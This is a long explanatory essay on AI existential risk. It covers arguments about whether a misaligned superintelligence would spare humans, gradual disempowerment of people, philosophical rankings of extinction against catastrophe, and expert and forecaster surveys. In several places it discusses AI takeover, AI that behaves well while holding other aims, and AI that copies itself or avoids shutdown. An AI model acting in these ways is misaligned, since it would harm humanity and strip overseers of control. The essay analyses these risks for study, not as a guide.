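Soares compares humans with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them too, but Soares thinks making a superintelligence care about humans even a little is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

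In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's preferences would affect one another. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might still edit them to suit its other tastes, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony.

They also argue that an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" in many ways, and that most would turn out badly. It might grant every wish, including the first one anyone made for humanity's destruction. It might bind people permanently to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these examples to illustrate how few of the possible ways would turn out well, not as predictions.

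Christiano objected to an earlier version of this argument in 2023. He said that when people try to help someone who strongly dislikes the help, they usually try a different approach, and that they don't need a complete theory of that person's good to avoid murdering them. Soares answered that people might endorse each small change and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But he said the exchange had made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them.

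People survive in many of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples. Their argument therefore better supports the claim that an AI that cares slightly about people might not give them a good life than the claim that humans would go extinct.

According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an important crux between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil is how relevant the good behaviour of today's AI systems is to this question. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice, since it could have many reasons for acting that way. Current behaviour is still some evidence about what training produces, but the dispute is about systems that people can't switch off or retrain, as they can today's.

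### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, much of the incentive to serve people disappears.

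The economy is the clearest case. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Businesses serve consumers because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because their work is worth paying for.

AI could break this link, since a company can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years. Employers must also pay taxes and meet safety rules for human workers but face few such requirements for AI. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Once workers expect AI to take their jobs, they have less reason to learn the skills, which gives employers more reason to replace them.

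States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even regimes that committed terrible abuses still needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. AI could remove that limit by ending states' dependence on people. For example, a government that raised most of its money from AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

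Culture also depends on people to make it and pass it on, so a custom that killed everyone who adopted it would soon die out. If AI produced most news and art and kept many people company, ideas could spread widely even if they harmed the people who heard them.

These changes would reinforce one another. People might want the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of that money on influencing politicians and public opinion, and the resulting laws would increase their profits. This could happen even if no AI rebelled or deceived anyone and every system did what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough.

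### Comfort, poverty or extinction

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but their share of economic power shrinks. Measured economic growth would stay high throughout, but almost all economic activity would eventually serve AI operations unrelated to human needs.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy stops maintaining the supply chains they rely on. Kulveit and colleagues say this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

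That last step needs more support. High prices can starve people who buy their food, but subsistence farmers buy very little. For them to die too, the AI economy would have to take their land or make the planet uninhabitable, and people would have to be too weak to prevent it. Gradual disempowerment could explain why people were that weak, but industrial expansion would cause the deaths.

Growiec and Prettner likewise allow for extinction long after AI has taken control, which could follow a chance event or happen because the AI gains a new ability or learns something that changes its plans. They count people voluntarily handing decisions to AI as "takeover". Greenblatt's definition excludes power that AI systems gain by trading with people and largely keeping their side of the deals, so his 25% chance of extinction should not be applied to a gradual, voluntary transfer.

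### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Technology has usually made people better off in the long run, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI might be different. Earlier machines replaced people at narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left them to do more complex work, which they think AI might do as well. Their argument depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If people remained essential for even a modest share of important work, they would keep some bargaining power.

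Another objection is that people would notice the process and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures on the economy, politics and culture would make it hard for people to coordinate to do so. Governments have sometimes banned profitable practices, such as child labour, but often under pressure from voters and unions. Strikes lose their force when an employer can replace the strikers with AI, so people would have to act while employers still needed them.

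Institutions also support many people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners receive money and medical care, but they can vote and have relatives who work. Oil-rich states are a closer comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing their citizens much. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, while Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens generous benefits but much less political power. These cases suggest that people can remain comfortable after losing economic leverage, and can also keep political power if strong institutions are already in place. But all three states still rely on people to run them.

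AI systems may also not be the ones to gain power. If they reliably obeyed their owners, the result would be an oligarchy of those owners. Kulveit and colleagues respond that AI systems would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for even their owners to oversee. An owner who approves whatever the AI recommends may have little more control than anyone else.

### When the loss becomes permanent

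Sienicki and Sienicki write that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may still be able to overrule a decision, replace the system or change the arrangement through their institutions. The loss of human influence becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore it.

Growiec and Prettner expect a loss of human control to become permanent because AI abilities grow much faster than human ones, so people who failed to regain control one year would have even less chance the next. Dependence on AI could also keep people from regaining control, even if the AI didn't resist. If shutting it down would cut off food and medicine, and nobody remembered how to supply them without it, people might keep the legal right to shut it down but never dare to use it. This obstacle is less permanent, because people could relearn the skills if they had time and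 the AI allowed it.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t and C_control is society's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so for now nobody can calculate the gap. A growing gap also doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may still have a margin to spare.

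EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* argues for an early-warning system for AI takeover. Halting AI development could mean giving up large benefits and would require a very powerful regulator, so governments need good evidence before they act. But an AI planning a sudden takeover has a reason to hide the signs. A gradual loss of control would leave more evidence, such as a falling share of income going to labour, but labour's share could also fall in a society where people owned the machines and still made the decisions.

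A better test of human control would be whether people can still reverse decisions they have given to AI. Researchers could count how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation and how often the officials' decision then stands. A city could try running its water supply without AI for a week, and a ministry could try switching to a competing system. If a trial succeeded, it would show that people could still take back control in that area. If officials refused to try because the risk was too great, the city or ministry would already have lost much of its practical control, though perhaps not permanently.

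## How the outcomes are ranked by how bad they are

People who agree on what a disaster would do can still disagree on how bad it would be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

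His reason was how much time humanity may have left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history lasted a day, civilisation so far would take up less than a second.

### Working the numbers twice

About eight billion people are alive. If only they matter, and every death is equally bad, the war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the survivors adds another 80 million. On these assumptions most people are right, because going from peace to 99% dead is 99 times as bad as going from 99% to 100%.

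Now suppose that future people count as much as present ones, and that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild completely. Extinction then costs 80 million lives plus all the people who would have lived later. If F is the number of those future people in billions, the last 1% outweighs the first 99% when

0.08 + F > 7.92,

or when F is more than 7.84 billion. A recovered world with about 130 million births a year, roughly today's number, would produce that many people in sixty years. Parfit's ranking therefore doesn't need a billion-year future.

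Parfit's argument depends on the survivors recovering. Suppose they have a chance p of rebuilding, and that if they fail, humanity's future, F, is lost as well. The loss from the first 99% of deaths is then 7.92 + (1 − p)F, and the loss from the last 1% is 0.08 + pF. If p is below 50%, the first 99% is worse however large F is. Someone who doubts that the survivors could rebuild can therefore value future generations as highly as Parfit did and still agree with the majority that the first 99% is the greater loss.

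Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would regret the loss of all the happiness that extinction prevents. Other people, who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret the loss of future achievements. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which he considered the youngest and least advanced of these pursuits.

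### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, which he called "maxipok", even a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be an OK outcome if the world fully recovered.

The case for the rule rests on the size of the future. In 2013 Bostrom gave a conservative estimate of at least 10¹⁶ future human lives, roughly what a billion people at a time would add up to over a billion years. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average,

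10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸,

or 100 million lives. An earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), applied similar reasoning to the speed of progress. Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in settling space if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point, because the resources out there will last for billions of years.

### Whether extinction is bad, and why

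Philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would be bad at all if everyone freely chose not to have children and the last generation lived comfortably and died of old age.

Some people think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths of the people it happens to, so they would see nothing bad in an extinction that involved neither. They would still think it horrific for an AI to kill all eight billion people, but only slightly worse than if it left a few million alive. On this view, a slow, agonising disaster that killed 90% of humanity could even be worse than a sudden, painless extinction.

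Knowing that extinction was coming would add to the harm. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value in their own lives depends on expecting others to live after them. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see little point in continuing their work. So even someone who counts only harm to the people alive at the time has reason to think a foreseen extinction is worse than the deaths alone would make it.

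Others think the lost future is bad in itself, and usually far worse than the deaths. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes, though a couple does no wrong by having none.

A third group thinks it would be better if humanity no longer existed. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence always harms a person, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. Greaves mentions another argument, that humans harm other species so much that even a utilitarian who adds up all welfare would consider early extinction an improvement. Most people who hold such views oppose killing anyone to bring extinction about, and Benatar wants people to stop having children instead. They can therefore agree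 that it would be terrible for an AI to exterminate humanity, but still think the world would be better without humans.

### Counting only people who exist anyway

Person-affecting views give a reason to leave the lost future out of the ranking. On the strictest version, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born miss nothing, so their absence is not worse for anybody.

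Parfit thought person-affecting views failed because large decisions change who is born. Suppose a government chooses a risky way of storing nuclear waste, and a leak kills thousands of people centuries later. A safer policy would have led different couples to meet and have different children, so those victims would never have existed. If their lives were worth living until the leak, the risky policy was not worse for any of them. Yet it was plainly a bad choice, and a strict person-affecting view cannot explain why.

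The alternatives have problems too. If a world's goodness is the total welfare in it, then a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He hoped someone would find a theory that avoided both difficulties, but admitted that he had not found one.

Counting only existing people can also make a high risk of extinction look acceptable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and a superintelligence that went well might cure ageing. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. Building it then raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about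 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the quadrillions who might live later. Bostrom says he left out the impersonal perspective and other important factors, so the paper is not his overall verdict on timing.

Even if we ignore future generations, adding up years of life would equally justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would reject that deal, which suggests that the total leaves out something important, such as fairness or the victims' consent.

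### When survival is worse than extinction

Some ethical views give relieving suffering priority over creating happiness. In a future where the average life contains 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, each life adds 8 units of value if the two count equally. If suffering counts six times as much, each life adds 10 − 12 = −2 units, and the future gets worse the longer it lasts.

Some dystopias rank as worse than extinction even without giving suffering extra weight. If most lives in a permanent tyranny contained more suffering than happiness, the total harm would eventually outweigh that of everyone dying. Many people with person-affecting views would agree, since they see no loss in happy lives that never begin but think it wrong to create miserable ones. Greaves therefore expects even people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad to count a lasting totalitarian takeover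 as an existential catastrophe.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) takes this further with an imagined hell in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Making this hell ten times larger would plausibly make it ten times worse, even though making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better. If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, even a tiny chance of the largest possible hell could make humanity's survival bad on average.

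A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the Forethought article, objects that such futures are very unlikely because people who preferred death could end their lives. The reader makes an exception for suffering that someone creates on purpose as a threat. The objection is reasonable for free adults, but much weaker for animals and for conscious software whose owner would not let it stop.

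### What people think when researchers ask them

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether most people see Parfit's comparison as he expected. They asked participants to rank no catastrophe, one that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

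The study randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. In the "utopia" version, any survivors would recover, and humanity would then live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way.

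The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
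| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Every change of wording raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, though the rise for sterilisation in the American sample was small enough that it could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally neglect the long term and focus on the victims, which makes the death of 80% of people seem nearly as bad as the death of everyone. Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

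That explanation is plausible, but the experiment allows another. The reminder and the utopia version also told participants that survivors could or would recover, which the plain version did not. Anyone who assumed that humanity would never recover from losing 80% of its people had good reason to think most of the damage was already done. A version that added only that humanity would recover could have separated the two explanations.

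*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of people in American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten thought it would be good. Given a list of reasons why it would be bad, Americans most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to future generations and the pain of those who died. People evidently care about the lost future when asked about it.

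Survey participants also want more spent on preventing extinction. In one American sample, the median answer for how much of global income should go to it was 11%, and the median estimate of current spending was 2%. But when another American sample ranked eight priorities, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment, researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to become society's top priority. The median answer was 20%. It fell to 9.5% among participants who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, presumably because the comparison made the stakes clearer. Yet those participants gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or schools than the others did.

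### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

Someone can accept that future people matter and still reject Bostrom's calculation. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* that such calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing risk.

One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single century with the risk over the whole future. To last a billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of doing so, it would need an average risk below about two in a million per century. Ord, by comparison, puts existential risk at one in six over the next century. Increasing humanity's chance of lasting the full billion years by even a millionth of a percentage point would therefore require an extraordinary level of safety, though the improvement sounds tiny.

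The reduction could instead apply to this century's risk alone, but then the calculation has to include the risk in later centuries. If that later risk is 1% per century, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries. With a billion people in each, the future contains about 10¹¹ lives instead of 10¹⁶, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk saves about 1,000 lives instead of 100 million. Thorstad adds that populations may shrink, so we should not assume that future people will fill all the available space.

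In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he shows that pessimism about risk can weaken the case for reducing it. Let each century be worth v, and let r be the chance of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% every century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth, and eliminating this century's risk raises it to five. If the risk is 1% every century, eliminating this century's risk raises the expected value from 99 centuries' worth to 100. The gain is one century's worth in both cases because later risks remain.

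People who give existential risk overwhelming priority usually assume that the danger is temporary. According to this "time of perils" hypothesis, if humanity gets through the next century or so, the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. If it fell to one in a million per century, humanity's expected future would last a million centuries, and making this century safer would again be enormously valuable. A common reason for believing the hypothesis is that a superintelligent AI that did what people wanted might protect them from every later threat. Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself as explosively as people who make this argument often assume. Rapid progress in AI weakens that doubt, but it is not evidence that risk would stay low for a million centuries.

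A defender of Bostrom could reply that the hypothesis only needs a small chance of being true. With a 1% chance of a future that contains 10¹⁵ lives, the expected number is still 10¹³, and cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 100,000 lives. The arithmetic is right, but the 1% is a guess, and almost the entire result depends on it. A million centuries of near-perfect safety is also an extraordinary claim, and the podcast episode *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk* discusses Thorstad's objections alongside the principle that such claims require extraordinary evidence.

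### Survival compared with a better future

MacAskill thinks the future is very valuable but questions whether survival should be the top priority. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the opening essay of his series, treats the value of the future as the chance of "surviving" multiplied by how good the future is if humanity survives. "Surviving" means avoiding any near-term catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, so an AI takeover with that result would count as a failure to survive even if it kept humans alive.

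Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is on average 10% as good as the best one it could achieve. Removing all risk to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the average quality of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would match the 2% gain from removing all risk.

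This comparison depends heavily on both estimates. If S is the chance of survival and Q is the quality of the future as a fraction of the best possible, improving quality could add more value than improving survival when S is greater than Q. With a 20% chance of survival and a future half as good as possible, guaranteeing survival would be worth four times as much as perfecting the future. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

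Many readers will find the 10% low. MacAskill argues that even a world most people would call a utopia might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. He compares it to a medieval peasant's idea of paradise, which resembles life in a rich country today. He also notes that a world that only just avoided extinction is probably badly coordinated or otherwise vulnerable, so the futures people save by preventing extinction may be worse than average.

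MacAskill sees tractability as the weakest part of his case. Perfecting the future may be worth 36 times as much as guaranteeing survival, but it could easily be more than 36 times as hard, so he claims only that the two are in the same range of importance. Replies to *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), his forum post introducing the series, give an example of the difficulty. Legal rights for digital minds could protect them from abuse, but could also leave humans with no power if those minds vastly outnumbered people. Another reply supports MacAskill on the grounds that survival is good only if the future it leads to is good.

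Forethought's 2026 article uses similar reasoning against maxipok. In its example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian rule would make every future century 5% worse. If a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government (99% × 100) and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice because it prevents an existential catastrophe, even though the expected value is lower.

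Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. Forethought considers several reasons to expect this, including the idea that any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is right and do it. But an immortal dictator might never care what was right, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Different groups could also settle different parts of space, and some might use their share well and others waste it. The value of the whole future could then lie anywhere between the extremes.

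Several commenters on *Against Maxipok* defend the maxipok rule. One points out that Bostrom called it a rule of thumb, so a few failures do not refute it. The same commenter suspects that most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of those futures' value, and would therefore already count as existential catastrophes. If so, much of the disagreement is about labels, because preventing such an arrangement would be a way of following maxipok.

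Another comment argues that survival is easier to agree on than values. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values should last forever. MacAskill tries to avoid this problem by aiming for "viatopia", his term for a society with little existential risk in which many moral views can thrive and many futures remain open. Governments might accept that more readily than a detailed plan for the future, though they would still have to agree on who makes irreversible decisions.

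### What present lives alone can justify

A government has a strong reason to prevent catastrophes even if it hasn't settled which outcomes are worse. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of a country's present citizens, already supports spending far more on prevention than governments do.

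The method starts from what people will pay for their own safety. If a typical person would pay $10,000 to reduce their chance of dying by one in a thousand, a thousand such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of about this size when they decide whether a road barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost. About 340 million people live in the United States, so a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a disaster that would kill them all prevents 340,000 expected deaths. At $10 million each, that is worth $3.4 trillion. In a forum post, MacAskill likewise estimates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion for such a reduction.

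Shulman and Thornley describe measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This estimated reduction is the weakest part of their case, because nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of something that has never happened. But with the rounded figures above, and for a disaster that would kill every American, a reduction of only about 0.012 percentage points would make the measures worth $400 billion.

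Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should not base their policy on the value of the distant future. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, that reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today to reduce the risk slightly, and voters in a democracy would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley think policy based on present lives would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

The two approaches differ most over measures that would help only a few people survive. Suppose a refuge could keep 10,000 people alive through a disaster that killed everyone else, and the chance of such a disaster is one in a thousand. The refuge would save ten lives on average, so a government that counts only present lives, and values each at about $10 million, should pay about $100 million for it. For someone who agrees with Parfit and thinks the 10,000 could rebuild, the refuge would be worth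 far more, because every later generation would descend from them.

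## How probability estimates change with the outcome asked about

Whether a refuge is worth building depends on how likely people are to need it, and the one-in-a-thousand chance in the last example is only an assumption. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but human extinction has never happened, and Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI causing it. Researchers therefore ask AI experts and skilled forecasters for their best guesses.

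Quoted values of p(doom) are hard to compare because they can differ in deadline and conditions as well as in outcome. Davila Montenegro (2026) points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that a date adds a further claim, because AI could have dangerous abilities by 2030 even if nobody releases it and its safeguards hold. Conditions are easy to overlook. Someone might see a 50% chance that AI surpasses people this century and, if it does, a 10% chance that it kills everyone before the century ends. Their estimate of extinction this century by this route is 5%, but a headline could quote the 10%.

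### The survey of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the stated cause or deadline differed.

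| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers are inconsistent. The median probability that inability to control advanced AI would cause the outcome was twice the median for AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so cannot be more probable. A smaller survey in 2022 found the same ratio. Perhaps a specific cause is easier to imagine than a general one. Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. Respondents may think nearly all the danger will come within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline.

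The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A writer can therefore quote the mean of 16% to alarm people or the median of 5% to reassure them.

Each of these figures covers both extinction and disempowerment, so none is a probability of extinction alone. A respondent who answered 5% might have meant a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 4% chance that people survive but are disempowered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that the split is unclear, and that some evidence suggests literal extinction is only a small part. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

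Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question, in which they were to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. This mean is lower than any in the table, even though respondents were to assume very capable AI and the worst category was at least as broad. Dividing up 100% may have made people think more about the good outcomes.

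AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ, written in late 2025, still describes those results as "coming soon".

### Catastrophe and extinction in the forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 participants about catastrophe and extinction separately in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some participants were experts on AI or other risks. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead.

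The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000, according to an EA Forum post that FRI co-wrote. A disaster with 4,000 survivors therefore counted as extinction. Most extinctions also counted as catastrophes, since a disaster that quickly kills everyone also kills more than 10%.

The table gives each group's median forecasts for AI. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

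| Group and date | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe ÷ extinction | Implied chance that humanity survives a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 18 | 94% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 4.5 | 78% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 | 75% |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 | 99% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 | 96% |
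| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 | 82% |

Both groups thought humanity would probably survive an AI catastrophe. The experts' forecasts for 2100 imply that about one in four catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply a little under one in five. The groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen, which the experts thought nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did. The implied chance of survival is lower for later deadlines, presumably because forecasters expect later AI to be more capable.

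These ratios are rough because the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction may come from different people. A slow decline to fewer than 5,000 people would also count as extinction but not as a catastrophe if no five-year period had enough deaths.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but less likely to cause extinction. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice their figure for AI, and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. These estimates imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. The difference between AI and nuclear weapons fits Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument that an intelligent agent could pursue survivors whom a war would miss. Some participants doubted that AI would make the great effort needed to kill the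 millions of people who live in remote places.

Much of the superforecasters' optimism came from doubting that very capable AI would arrive soon. In a survey after the tournament, they gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by then, they raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even with this shared assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'. The medians without the assumption differ from those in the table because only some participants answered the later survey.

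Thirteen participants from Samotsvety, another forecasting group, gave a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. A takeover that killed nobody would count in Samotsvety's forecast but not in FRI's, so the two could differ even if the forecasters agreed about the risks. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If about half of takeovers killed most people, as Christiano's estimates suggest, a 25% chance of takeover would imply about a 12% chance of catastrophe, which is close to the AI experts' forecast and far above the superforecasters'.

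### A longer horizon and more outcomes

After the tournament, FRI brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI and gave them eight weeks to find out why. According to an EA Forum summary of the resulting report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, and the 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts.

In a Forecasting Research Institute project, a group sceptical of AI risk and a group concerned about it forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or annual world output stayed below $1 trillion. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

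FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The median probability that at least one of these would happen was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group.

The two groups nearly agreed on the wider question of how likely AI was to eventually cause a terrible outcome. This does not show that the sceptics had come to expect extinction, because their 30% also covers outcomes in which people are miserable but nobody has died.

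FRI changed both the deadline and the outcomes, so the two medians are not enough to tell how much each change contributed. The deadline probably mattered a good deal. When FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics who expected AI to take that long had little reason to expect it to destroy humanity before 2100. Both groups gave a chance of around 90% that AI would outperform people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100, but some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many tasks would still require people.

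Broadening the outcome can also change an estimate, even if the deadline stays the same. One commenter on the summary broadly agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction about a fifth as likely. FRI's definition of existential catastrophe would exclude some of those other outcomes, such as a comfortable population permanently losing control to AI, as long as the population and the economy stay large enough.

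The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group assumed that more intelligent species tend to drive less intelligent ones extinct.

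### What experts expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey from May and June 2026, in which FRI asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people within five years. FRI described two ways that AI might develop by 2030: a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

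| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
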